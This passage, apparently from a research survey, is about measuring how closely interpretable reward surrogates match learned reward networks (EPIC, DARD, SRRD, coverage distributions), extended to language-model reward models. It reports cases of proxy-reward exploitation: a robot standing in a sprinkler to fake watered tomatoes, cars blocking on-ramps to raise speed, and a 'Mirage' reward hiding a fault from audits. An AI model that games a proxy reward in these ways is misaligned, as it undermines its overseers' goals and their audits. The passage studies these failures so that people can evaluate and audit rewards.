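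DARD ranked the two Reacher networks correctly, but their distances were close, at 0.050 and 0.064, even though return fell from 82.3 to 32.8. In a wider test with 128 random weightings of Reacher's three reward terms, smaller DARD distances generally went with higher returns. Some exceptions were rewards that were close to the true one but hard to learn from, because they came mostly from reaching the target.

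Replacing the correct transition model with a learned one usually changed the distance little. The exception was Reacher with transitions from an expert, where the distance for the network trained on real transitions fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The learned model tended to predict too much movement, which often put the arm outside the region around the target where the rewards were hardest to match. Such errors can hide real differences between rewards. For example, if two rewards differ only on collisions, a driving model that never predicts a collision could make them look equivalent, unless the recorded transitions include collisions.

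### Where DARD goes wrong

DARD works badly when all the moves available to the agent earn nearly the same reward. Subtracting the nearby rewards then removes almost everything except the learned reward's small errors. Wulfe and colleagues found this in Point Maze, a navigation task with very short time steps, when they used transitions from random actions to measure the distance between the true reward and a network trained on it.

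| Point Maze | DARD | EPIC | No canonicalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original time step | 0.195 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Five times longer | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Judging from the formula, small trees would probably be especially prone to this problem. If every transition in the calculation falls into the same leaf, with reward c, the canonical reward is c + γc − c − γc = 0. With short time steps and few leaves, this happens nearly everywhere except close to a boundary between leaves. The DARD distance would then depend on a few boundary crossings, and could be large even for a tree whose rewards are close to the network's throughout.

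Skalse and colleagues raise two theoretical objections to DARD. First, it came without a bound on regret. Second, it removes shaping but not S′-redistribution, a change to the rewards that leaves each action's expected reward the same. Because DARD, unlike EPIC, assumes fixed transition probabilities, there is no good reason for it to count such changes as differences.

Changing the reward for an impossible transition is a case of S′-redistribution, because an outcome with probability zero adds nothing to the expected reward. Such a change can therefore alter the DARD distance without altering the value of any policy. For example, suppose the agent in the three-state example can now only stay where it is or move from A to B, B to C, or C to A. Suppose also that a surrogate matches the goal formula on all six possible transitions but gives a reward of 7 instead of 1 for the impossible transition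 from A to C.

For the move from A to B, S′ is A or B and S″ is B or C. One of the four pairings is the jump from A to C, so the error of 6 enters with a weight of −γ/4 and lowers the canonical reward by 0.75. The canonical reward for staying at C falls in the same way. Over the six possible moves, the surrogate's DARD distance from the network is 0.43, almost the same as its EPIC distance of 0.44. As the error grows without limit, the DARD distance approaches 0.85, while the EPIC distance approaches only 0.61. This example is unusually unfavorable to DARD because every state is close to every other. In a large environment, most impossible jumps would never enter DARD's formula.

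Skalse and colleagues also tested how well each distance predicts regret in random environments with 32 states. The correlation was 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC, so DARD gained little from using the transition model. However, their version of DARD also draws the two states of each scored transition independently, while Wulfe and colleagues score transitions from the environment. The test therefore scored impossible transitions directly, and it is weak evidence about DARD as Wulfe and colleagues used it.

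### When only some rewards are on record

A related problem arises when someone has rewards for a list of transitions but cannot run the reward function on others. An auditor could be in this position if a company shares logs of a network's outputs but not the network. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos show that EPIC's usual estimate then fails to cancel the shaping. It divides each sum of rewards by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing, so each missing transition counts as a reward of 0.

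They demonstrate this with eight states, one action, γ = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for every transition. They canonicalised the reward for one transition 1,000 times, each time with shaping from new random potentials of magnitude up to 20. Since only the shaping changed, the result should have been the same each time, and it was when every transition was recorded. The standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing. DARD varied less in the same test.

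Their alternative is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). It starts from DARD's averages for leaving s and s′, but replaces DARD's term R(S′, A, S″) with an average over the whole sample, as in EPIC. This leaves some potentials uncancelled, so SRRD adds four more averages to remove them:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

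The six sets come from the recorded transitions:

- S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₅ the states that follow those in S₁.
- S₂ contains the non-terminal states that follow s, and S₆ the states that follow those in S₂.
- S₃ contains every state from which a recorded transition starts, and S₄ the states that follow those in S₃.

Only the averages over transitions from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅ pair states that may not follow each other. Even these averages include some recorded transitions, because S₃ contains S₂ and S₄ contains S₁.

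Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that SRRD removes all shaping if every reward in the formula is available. When some are missing, they bound the leftover shaping relative to the largest value the canonical reward could take. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the bound is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/3Z for SRRD. The proof assumes that almost all transitions in which the second state actually follows the first are available.

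This ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. In the proof's worst case, all three methods leave the same amount of shaping, 2M. The bounds differ because the proof divides 2M by 2Z for EPIC, 3Z for DARD and 6Z for SRRD, according to how many reward terms remain in each formula. SRRD therefore has the lowest bound because its formula has the most terms. The researchers warn that the order may not hold in practice.

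Their experiments give SRRD better support. They compared pairs of equivalent rewards on a 20-by-20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls, using transitions sampled from 1 to 2,000 runs of a random policy. SRRD's distances approached the correct value of 0 with fewer transitions than DARD's or EPIC's. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the samples covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, however long it ran, and EPIC did little better than a comparison without canonicalisation.

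In a second experiment, they used the distances to identify which agent a reward function came from, by finding the most similar reward functions whose agents were known. They tried seven environments and four kinds of reward, some handwritten and some inferred from the agents' behaviour. For handwritten rewards on the grid, the accuracy was 69.3% with EPIC, 70.0% with DARD and 75.8% with SRRD. SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations of environment and reward, while DARD beat EPIC in only 12. But a distance that works well for identifying agents could still be an inaccurate measure of how well a tree matches a network.

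A simpler fix is to divide each sum by the number of recorded transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues found that this generally made the distances more accurate when many transitions were missing, although SRRD still did best. Anyone who can run both the network and the surrogate has no missing rewards, so SRRD is useful to them mainly because it can leave out transitions on which the rewards are unreliable.

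### Trees and formulas outside their data

Even on a transition that cannot happen, a tree's output stays between its lowest and highest leaf values. But two trees that agree on every possible transition can still have a nonzero distance between them if the comparison includes impossible ones. The examples below are hand calculations that illustrate what the formulas imply. They don't show how often such cases occur in practice.

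Suppose a vehicle on a 1,000-metre track moves one metre if the throttle is high and stays still if it is low. Half of the track is a restricted zone. The first tree gives a reward of −1 if the vehicle is in the zone and moves more than half a metre, and the second gives −1 if it is in the zone and the throttle is high. Both give 0 otherwise. The trees agree on every real transition, but EPIC pairs states at random, and nearly all of those pairs are more than half a metre apart. The first tree's average reward for leaving a state in the zone is therefore about −1, while the second tree's is −0.5.

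With γ = 0.5 and even coverage of the track and both throttle settings, the EPIC distance between the trees is about 0.17. The DARD distance is about 0.05, because DARD considers jumps of at most two metres. At γ = 0.99, the corrections for leaving s and s′ almost cancel because the two states are so close, so the EPIC distance is nearly zero.

Formulas can produce much larger errors because nothing limits their output. Suppose a formula fits the network's rewards on the track well but includes the stray term −0.001 × (distance moved)². On real transitions, this term changes the reward by at most 0.001. On a jump from one end of the track to the other, it contributes −1,000. Its average over random destinations ranges from about −83 in the middle of the track to −333 at the ends, so the formula's canonical rewards mostly reflect where the vehicle is. In DARD's formula, the same term never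 exceeds 0.004 in size. A formula containing a logarithm or a division may have no value on an impossible transition, which would leave the EPIC distance undefined.

Wulfe and colleagues' reward networks use tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, so the predicted reward levels off far from the data. A polynomial fitted to such a network keeps growing there, so its predictions diverge from the network's even if the two match closely wherever the agent can go.

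In distillation, unlike in learning from people, the network can supply a reward for any transition, possible or not, so the surrogate can be fitted to shuffled transitions as well as real ones. This would penalise the stray term heavily and show whether the network responds to distance or to throttle, which real transitions alone cannot reveal. But a small tree has few leaves, and any leaf used to reproduce the network's noise on impossible transitions is unavailable for the transitions an agent will make.

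## Over which states should the agreement be measured?

After leaving out impossible transitions, the evaluator still has to choose how much weight to give each possible one. Most of the scores are averages over transitions, and the four-leaf tree's fit looks excellent or worthless depending on which transitions are used.

### Reweighting the three-state example

The table scores both surrogates on smaller and smaller sets of transitions, with equal weight on each transition in a set.

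| Transitions | Variance of the network's rewards | Tree: MSE | Tree: R² | Goal formula: MSE | Goal formula: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 9.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 11 | −0.15 |
| The six that start at A or C | 1.56 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 3 | −0.93 |
| The four that start and end at A or C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C to C | 0 | 0.25 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

The tree's errors hardly change from row to row. Its R² falls because the network's rewards vary less, so errors of the same size make up a larger share of the variance. Most of the variance in the first row comes from moves into and out of B, which the tree reproduces well.

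These sets correspond to different agents. An agent that starts anywhere and moves at random makes all nine transitions equally often. An agent trained on the tree avoids B but has no preference between A and C. If it breaks ties at random, it ends up making the four transitions between A and C equally often. The tree explains none of the variation in the network's rewards on those four transitions.

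An agent trained on the network goes to C and stays there. R² is undefined for that single transition because there is no variance to explain. The tree's reward is 0.5 too low for staying at C and 0.5 too high for staying at A. Only a comparison that includes both transitions reveals the problem, and this agent never stays at A.

### Fitting, canonicalising and testing

A study of a distilled surrogate can involve three distributions. The surrogate learns to match the network on transitions from the fitting distribution. EPIC removes shaping by averaging over random states and actions from the canonicalising distribution. The two rewards are compared on transitions from the coverage distribution.

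If the fitting and coverage distributions are the same, a good score shows only that the surrogate generalises to more data of the same kind. If the canonicalising and coverage distributions change together, readers can't tell which one changed the distance. Keeping the canonicalising distribution fixed solves this, but Skalse and colleagues warn that some of EPIC's theoretical results need those two distributions to match. A paper should therefore at least name its fitting, coverage and canonicalising distributions.

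### What each distribution can reveal

| Source of the transitions | Question the score answers | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The network's training data | Does the surrogate match the network where people's labels shaped it? | Behaviour that appears only when an agent optimises the reward |
| Random actions | Does it match on what an untrained agent does? | States that take skill to reach |
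| An expert's rollouts | Does it match during good behaviour? | Mistakes, and alternatives that the expert rejects |
| A mixture of random and expert actions | Does it match on and around good behaviour? | States far from anything either policy does |
| Uniform sampling of states and actions | Does it match over the whole state space? | Errors in small regions where an agent spends most of its time |
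| A policy trained on the network | Does it match where the network leads an agent? | States that only the surrogate rates highly |
| A policy trained on the surrogate | Does it match where the surrogate leads an agent? | States that only the network rates highly |

The last two rows matter to different users. Someone who wants to train agents on the surrogate needs to know whether it overrates some states, because its agents will seek out those states. An auditor needs to know whether the network rewards something that the surrogate leaves out, and an agent trained on the network is more likely to find it.

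Both policies take a lot of compute to train, and neither is unique. Training can fail or settle on different behaviour with a different random seed. Gleave and colleagues also note that the deployment environment may be unknown, so they recommend covering a broad range of plausible transitions instead of trying to predict which states the best policies will visit.

### The PointMaze experiment

Gleave and colleagues tested how much the coverage distribution matters in PointMaze, where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They compared learned rewards with a known true reward, so the results show how the distances behave but don't measure how faithfully a surrogate reproduces a network.

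They trained four reward networks. The first learned by regression on the true rewards, which makes it the closest counterpart to a distilled surrogate. The second learned from preferences between five-step trajectories. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy called the generator to imitate an expert and trains the reward network to distinguish the generator from the expert. One AIRL reward depended only on the state, and the other on the state and action.

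The comparison used three coverage distributions. The first came from a policy that took random actions, and the second from an expert policy that headed for the goal. The third came from switching between the two policies with probability 0.05 at each step, so each stayed in control for about 20 steps on average. The table gives EPIC distances multiplied by 1,000, along with the true return of agents trained from scratch on each reward. The wall is in a different place in the test maze.

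| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

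The order of the four learned rewards is the same under all three distributions, and no distance changes by as much as a factor of two. The two rewards with small distances also produced good agents in both mazes, even though all the transitions came from the training maze.

The two baselines, NPEC and episode return correlation (ERC), varied much more. Their distances are also multiplied by 1,000.

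| Reward | NPEC, random | NPEC, expert | NPEC, mixture | ERC, random | ERC, expert | ERC, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1.42 | 38.9 | 0.35 | 9.99 | 90.7 | 2.43 |
| Preferences | 8.51 | 1,333 | 9.74 | 24.9 | 360 | 19.6 |
| AIRL, state only | 817 | 2,706 | 488 | 549 | 523 | 240 |
| AIRL, state and action | 1,067 | 2,040 | 1,039 | 803 | 722 | 964 |

With NPEC, the state-only AIRL reward is 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward under random actions, but only twice as far under expert rollouts. The ratio falls from 22 to about 1.5 with ERC, and only from about 8 to 5 with EPIC. ERC still ranks the four rewards in the same order every time. NPEC swaps the two AIRL rewards under expert rollouts, but their confidence intervals overlap widely, so the swap may be noise. Several NPEC values also exceed the theoretical maximum of 1,000 on this scale, as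 they did in the walking tasks.

Two features of the design limit the conclusion about EPIC. EPIC's canonicalising distribution came from the coverage distribution, so the two changed together. The regression and preference networks were also trained on batches from one of the three coverage distributions, but the appendix doesn't specify which. Their small distances may be partly due to this overlap between training and test data.

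### Impossible and confined transitions

Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately bad distributions. The first shuffled the states and actions from random rollouts, so that the start state, action and end state were unrelated. The second drew every component of the states from a normal distribution. The third confined a random policy to a square 0.09 units wide that excluded the goal, which was 0.5 units away. The fourth followed a policy that went to the corner opposite the goal. The table again gives EPIC distances multiplied by 1,000.

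| Reward | Shuffled | Normal draws | Confined | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Preferences | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| AIRL, state only | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
| AIRL, state and action | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |

The main text reports that EPIC's ranking changes under only one of these distributions, but the appendix shows changes under two. The regression reward drops from first to third in the confined square, and the two AIRL rewards swap places in the wrong corner. NPEC's ranking also changes under these two. ERC needs complete episodes, so Gleave and colleagues could compute it only for these two distributions, and its ranking changed under both.

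The impossible transitions did not change EPIC's ranking, but both shuffling and normal draws gave the two good rewards, regression and preference, larger distances than ordinary random rollouts did. The AIRL distances barely changed with shuffling and fell with normal draws. The regression reward was 0.398 from the truth with normal draws, about 11 times its distance under random rollouts. In the confined square its distance was 0.705, almost the value for no correlation, although agents trained on it did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The true reward probably varies little in such a small area, so the correlation depends mostly on small errors. R² has a similar problem when the three-state agent stays at C.

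### The Mirage reward

EPIC can miss a rare but serious fault even when its ranking of learned rewards is stable. To show this, Gleave and colleagues wrote a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where the reward is higher than at the true goal. This state is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall. Random actions rarely lead there, and it isn't on the expert's path.

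| Distance from Mirage to the true reward, × 1,000 | Random | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 |
| NPEC | 0.68 | 6.30 | 597 |
| ERC | 35.3 | < 0.01 | 166 |

Under random rollouts, EPIC puts Mirage closer to the true reward than any learned reward. Under expert rollouts, Mirage's distance from the true reward is the same as the true reward's distance from itself, which is not exactly zero because of sampling error. Yet agents trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4 in the training maze, about as bad as agents trained on the worst AIRL reward. Even the 17.0 is unreliable, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 35.2, presumably because it depends on a few visits to the mirage.

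The mixture exposes the fault because the expert takes the agent around the wall and random actions then take it off the path. Pooling separate random and expert rollouts would probably not work as well, because neither policy alone often reaches the mirage. The mixture would also miss a mirage far enough from the states either policy visits.

In distillation, the network could have the same fault. Suppose a network has learned the Mirage reward and someone fits a tree to its outputs on random rollouts. The tree might never learn about the mirage, and the EPIC distance between the tree and the network would still be small on more random rollouts. An auditor who read the tree would find a sensible reward for reaching the goal. An agent trained on the network would be much more likely to reveal the difference, because the network gives its highest reward at the mirage.

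### Rewards that work for only one policy

The AIRL rewards looked better than they were for a different reason. The generator policies, which trained alongside the rewards, had true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, close to that of an agent trained on the true reward. Agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the generator made but not on those a new agent makes while learning.

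The distances only partly support this explanation. A generator that does almost as well as the expert should make similar transitions, yet the two rewards have EPIC distances of 0.52 and 0.93 from the true reward under expert rollouts. The generator also trained on a reward that kept changing, so its success doesn't show that it could have learned the task from the final version alone. Either way, testing a reward only through the policy trained with it can miss a failure that affects the next policy.

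### When a low average error doesn't limit the loss

How much an average error can grow when an agent moves to other states depends on how far its behaviour departs from the test data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound of this kind for rewards learned by language models. It rests on a general inequality, Cauchy-Schwarz, so it also works for a surrogate and a network. Let q be a transition's share of the coverage distribution and p its share of the transitions an agent makes, discounting later ones. The gap between the agent's average reward under the surrogate and under the network is then at most

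√(average of (p/q)² over the coverage distribution) × √MSE

The bound holds only if the coverage distribution includes every transition the agent makes and the average of (p/q)² is finite. If the agent behaves as in the test data, the first factor is 1.

An earlier example had an MSE of 0.01 over 10,000 equally weighted transitions, caused by a gap of 10 on one of them. An agent that repeats this transition forever has p/q = 10,000 there and 0 everywhere else. The first factor is 100 and the square root of the MSE is 0.1, so the bound is 10, which equals the agent's average error.

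To limit the loss from training on the surrogate, the bound has to cover both the network's best policy, which the surrogate may undervalue, and the policy the surrogate leads an agent to choose, which it may overvalue. Similarly, the limit on regret that Gleave and colleagues proved for EPIC loosens when either policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from correlation instead of squared error. Their proxy is a stand-in for a true reward, and they assume it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions of some base policy. If the new policy takes no action in any state where the base policy never takes it, then

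gain in true reward / σ ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward / σ′ − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

The gains are improvements in average reward over the base policy, and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. The divergence χ² is the average of p/q over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1, where q is now the base policy. When the right-hand side is negative, the new policy may be worse than the base policy, however high its proxy reward.

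One example is a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The true reward depends on how many tomatoes are watered. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The two rewards are correlated under the base policy, which has a true reward of 5.86. Optimising the proxy lowers the median true reward to 2.35. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. Cars trained to maximise it block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows faster while cars on the ramps wait.

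In the three-state example, the theorem's guarantee doesn't distinguish a better policy from a worse one. Suppose the base distribution weights all nine transitions equally and the network's reward is the true one. The tree's correlation with it is 0.991, and staying at C forever gives χ² = 9 − 1 = 8. The theorem then guarantees an average network reward at least 0.02 above the base average of −2/3. It guarantees the same for staying at A, because the tree rewards both moves equally, but the network's reward is 1 for staying at C and 0 for staying at A. The goal formula would lead an agent to the right choice, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because shaping makes its correlation negative.

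Laidlaw and colleagues also show that similar actions can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy moves patients' typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Scoring a surrogate on the states a policy reaches therefore requires running that policy, even if its actions closely resemble those already recorded.

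### Learning from the learner's own states

Research on imitating policies faced this problem earlier, because a copy that makes one mistake may end up in states that the original policy, the expert, never visited. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare two guarantees for a task of T steps with a loss of at most 1 per step. If the copy chooses the wrong action in a share ε of the states the expert visits, its total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. If ε is instead measured over the states the copy itself visits, the excess is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards.

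With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the first limit is 100, which is the highest total cost possible, so it guarantees nothing. The second limit is 2 if a single mistake adds at most u = 2 to the total cost. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, the second limit is little better than the first, because u may then be close to T.

Their algorithm, DAgger, collects the data that the second guarantee needs:

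1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and train a copy on them.
2. Run the copy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new copy on all the data so far, and repeat from step 2.

The algorithm finally returns the copy that does best in validation.

DAgger counts all wrong actions equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, which turns neural network policies into decision trees and also accounts for how serious a mistake could be. VIPER collects states in the same way as DAgger, then resamples them in proportion to the difference in expected return between the best action and the worst, so states where the choice of action hardly matters rarely appear in the resampled data.

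A constructed example shows why this helps. The best policy moves left along a row of states, then moves down at one of them and earns a reward of T. A policy that always moves left disagrees with the best policy only in that state, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. A policy that always moves right disagrees almost everywhere, yet it reaches another reward less than 1 below T. Counting wrong actions would therefore rank the always-left policy above the always-right one, even though it earns less.

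The weighting also made the trees smaller. In the Atari game Pong, the smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for DAgger. Both methods learn from states the tree itself reaches, so Bastani and colleagues attribute the difference to VIPER's focus on critical states.

### Applying the method to reward surrogates

These results concern policies, so applying them to reward surrogates is an extrapolation. The loop would be to fit a tree to the network's rewards, train an agent on the tree, record the agent's transitions, have the network score them, and refit the tree on all the data. Scoring takes little effort because the network replaces the human expert. But each round takes more computation than in DAgger, because a reward tree doesn't choose actions and an agent has to be trained on it first. The guarantees also don't carry over directly, since they count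 wrong actions rather than errors in reward.

The three-state example suggests that the loop can work. The agent trained on the four-leaf tree moves only between A and C. If it makes each of the four possible transitions, including staying in place, four times, this adds 16 transitions to the original nine. Among moves that start at A or C, greedy splitting then uses the fourth leaf to separate those that end at C from those that end at A. An agent that starts at A now goes to C and stays there, as the network's agent does.

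The new tree gives all three moves from B the same reward, −14/3, so an agent that starts at B still has no preference between going to A and going to C. Although the agent's behaviour improves, R² over the original nine transitions falls from 0.98 to 0.95. EPIC improves only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.44, because it gives as much weight to moves from B as to the others.

VIPER's weights wouldn't help here. Under the network's reward, the best action beats the worst by exactly 1 in every state, so all the weights are equal and the tree stays the same. The weights show where a wrong action does more harm, but a tree fitted by squared error still uses its leaves to reproduce the shaping. Removing the shaping before fitting addresses this directly and could be combined with the weighting.

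### Broad or on-policy coverage

Researchers disagree about whether to test on a wide range of transitions or on those that a particular policy makes. Gleave and colleagues favour broad coverage because a reward that leads to good behaviour in one environment may fail in another. In their example, someone ranks three destinations, and a learned reward gets the best one right but swaps the other two. An agent trained on this reward always goes to the best destination, so the error can't be detected from its own transitions. But if that destination becomes unreachable, the agent goes to the worst one instead of the second best.

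The argument for on-policy coverage is that errors matter in the states the agent visits, and those states change during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies rewards fitted to the outputs of an initial policy. These fits are inconsistent for later policies, so more data from the initial policy doesn't correct the error. In experiments with language models, results improved when the reward was refitted at intervals with more weight on outputs the current policy was likely to produce. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise argues that ordinary regression error doesn't match the purpose of a reward model, because optimisation concentrates on regions that may be rare in the training data.

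Adding the copy's own states to the data can also harm the copy. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, object that VIPER's extra data may include states the original policy never reaches, which then influence the tree's structure. Their method uses only the original policy's data and weights each action by how much worse it is than that policy's usual choice. They acknowledge that this method ignores the difference between the states the two policies reach, which is a problem for the small trees that people can read. To address this, they add a penalty for each action that differs from the original policy's.

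Fitting a small tree requires choosing which states to prioritise, because it has a limited number of leaves, but the tree can be tested on any number of state distributions. Held-out training data, a mixture of random and skilled behaviour, rollouts from an agent trained on the network, and rollouts from an agent trained on the surrogate each reveal faults that the others may miss. Averaging the scores would hide such a fault. For example, if we treat Mirage as a surrogate for the true reward, its three EPIC distances average 0.138, but the worst is 0.397, which shows that something is seriously wrong.

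The worst score is only informative if every distribution in the set is relevant to how people will use the network or the surrogate. Including the confined square would have given the regression reward a poor worst score, even though that reward trained good agents. Choosing the distributions before computing any scores prevents this mistake, and also prevents leaving out a distribution because the surrogate does badly on it. Reporting how much the network's rewards vary under each distribution also helps. If they hardly vary, even small errors can produce a poor R² or correlation, and the size of the errors is more informative.

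## Do these measures carry over to the reward models of language models?

Developers of language models also train reward networks, which they usually call reward models. A reward model takes as input a prompt and one complete response, and outputs a single score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model is the policy. It samples responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

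### What shaping becomes

Each response is in effect an episode of one step. The prompt x is the starting state, the response y is the action, and then the episode ends. Terminal states have zero potential, so shaping shrinks to −Φ(x), an offset that depends only on the prompt. (Process reward models, which score intermediate steps, are an exception, and ordinary shaping applies to them.)

The language model doesn't choose its prompts, so such an offset doesn't change which response is best. It doesn't affect the reward model's training either, because both responses in a labelled pair answer the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show in *Poolwise* that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the Bradley-Terry loss, the pairwise accuracy and the ranking within each prompt unchanged. The preference labels therefore don't determine the offset.

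EPIC's canonicalisation removes it. With γ = 0, the formula reduces to

C(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − E[r(x, Y)]

where Y is a random response to the same prompt. In other words, the scores should be centred within each prompt before anyone compares them. The EPIC distance then depends on the correlation between the centred scores of the reward model and those of the surrogate. The average still requires a choice of responses, and random strings of text would be as uninformative here as teleporting robots were in control tasks.

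### An example with two prompts

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to one prompt at 5.0 and 5.2, and two responses to another at −5.0 and −5.2. The table compares this model with three surrogates. The first predicts only each prompt's mean, the second swaps the two scores within each prompt, and the third reproduces the centred scores.

| | Reward model | Prompt means | Swapped | Centred |
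|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response 1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.2 | −0.1 |
| Prompt 1, response 2 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt 2, response 1 | −5.0 | −5.1 | −5.2 | 0.1 |
| Prompt 2, response 2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | −5.0 | −0.1 |
| R² on raw scores | | 0.9996 | 0.9985 | 0.0004 |
| R² on centred scores | | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

A surrogate that predicts each prompt's mean score is off by 0.1 on every response. Its squared errors sum to 0.04, while the squared deviations of the reward model's scores from their overall mean sum to 104.08. Its R² is therefore 0.9996, even though it gives the two responses in each pair the same score. The swapped surrogate has an R² almost as high, even though it ranks both pairs backwards.

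Ranking scores have the same problem if they pool the prompts. The four responses form six pairs, and ranking responses by their prompt's mean correctly orders the four pairs that cross prompts. With 500 prompts and four responses to each, only 0.15% of all pairs compare two responses to the same prompt, so Kendall's τ over the whole pool depends almost entirely on the other pairs.

The effect is less extreme in real reward models, but still large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured six of them on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human ratings. Between 34% and 64% of the variance in the models' scores came from differences between prompts, while the human ratings of the same responses showed essentially no such variance. A surrogate that predicted only the average score for each prompt would therefore have an R² of very roughly 0.34 to 0.64. It might not need the responses as input,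 since *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) aims to predict a response's reward before the language model has written it.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that a correlation pooled across prompts can overstate how well a judge distinguishes between responses to the same prompt. GPT-5, acting as the judge, rated four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these ratings with reference labels, so the results concern accuracy. The correlation was 0.47 across the whole pool but 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the top-rated response for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones.

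Ties were part of the reason. The judge used only about 20 different ratings and tied two thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 61%, though this was an easier test with two responses per prompt. Using a small tree to compare pairs wouldn't break its ties, because it would still be comparing the same few leaf values.

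### When the offset should stay

Centring is wrong when someone uses the scores to choose among responses to different prompts, for instance to filter training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled the responses to 378 prompts from the older HelpSteer dataset and kept the 30% with the highest scores. With the raw scores of the six reward models, the selected responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, lowered the average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Some prompts had better responses than others, and the raw scores reflected this.

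They also trained small reward models with and without a term that matches the average score for each prompt to the average human rating. For the larger of two sizes, leaving out the term raised accuracy within prompts from 0.753 to 0.761 but lowered the helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.118 points.

The two kinds of error are easy to report separately. If e is the surrogate's error on a response and ē is its average error on that prompt, then, with the same number of responses to every prompt,

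MSE = average of (e − ē)² + average of ē²

The first part matters for training on a reward model and for choosing the best response to a prompt, while the second matters only for choices across prompts. In the example, the surrogate that predicts prompt means has an error of 0.01 in the first part and none in the second.

### Readable stand-ins for reward models

Most interpretable methods in this field either learn from preference labels, as the reward trees for simulated flight did, or break an existing reward model into parts. Few produce a possible replacement for a reward model and then measure how closely it matches that model.

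The closest counterpart to a reward tree would be a decision tree over attributes of a response, such as how helpful or wordy it is. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists a study by Min Li from the same year that interprets language models' preferences through decision trees. The reward in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) is closer to a formula. The paper uses Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into rubric items, each describing one behaviour, and fits a reward over them. Items that mixed several behaviours were split so that each behaviour's contribution to the reward could be adjusted separately. Fitting the same kind of reward to the scores of an existing reward model would be distillation.

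Written principles are another option. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a language model propose principles that might explain a set of preferences, merges similar ones and keeps those that pass a test. The score is the share of the original annotations that a language model reproduces when it follows the final list, so it measures fidelity to the annotations rather than to a reward model. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), which refines the method, leaves extracting principles from a model's expressed preferences to future work.

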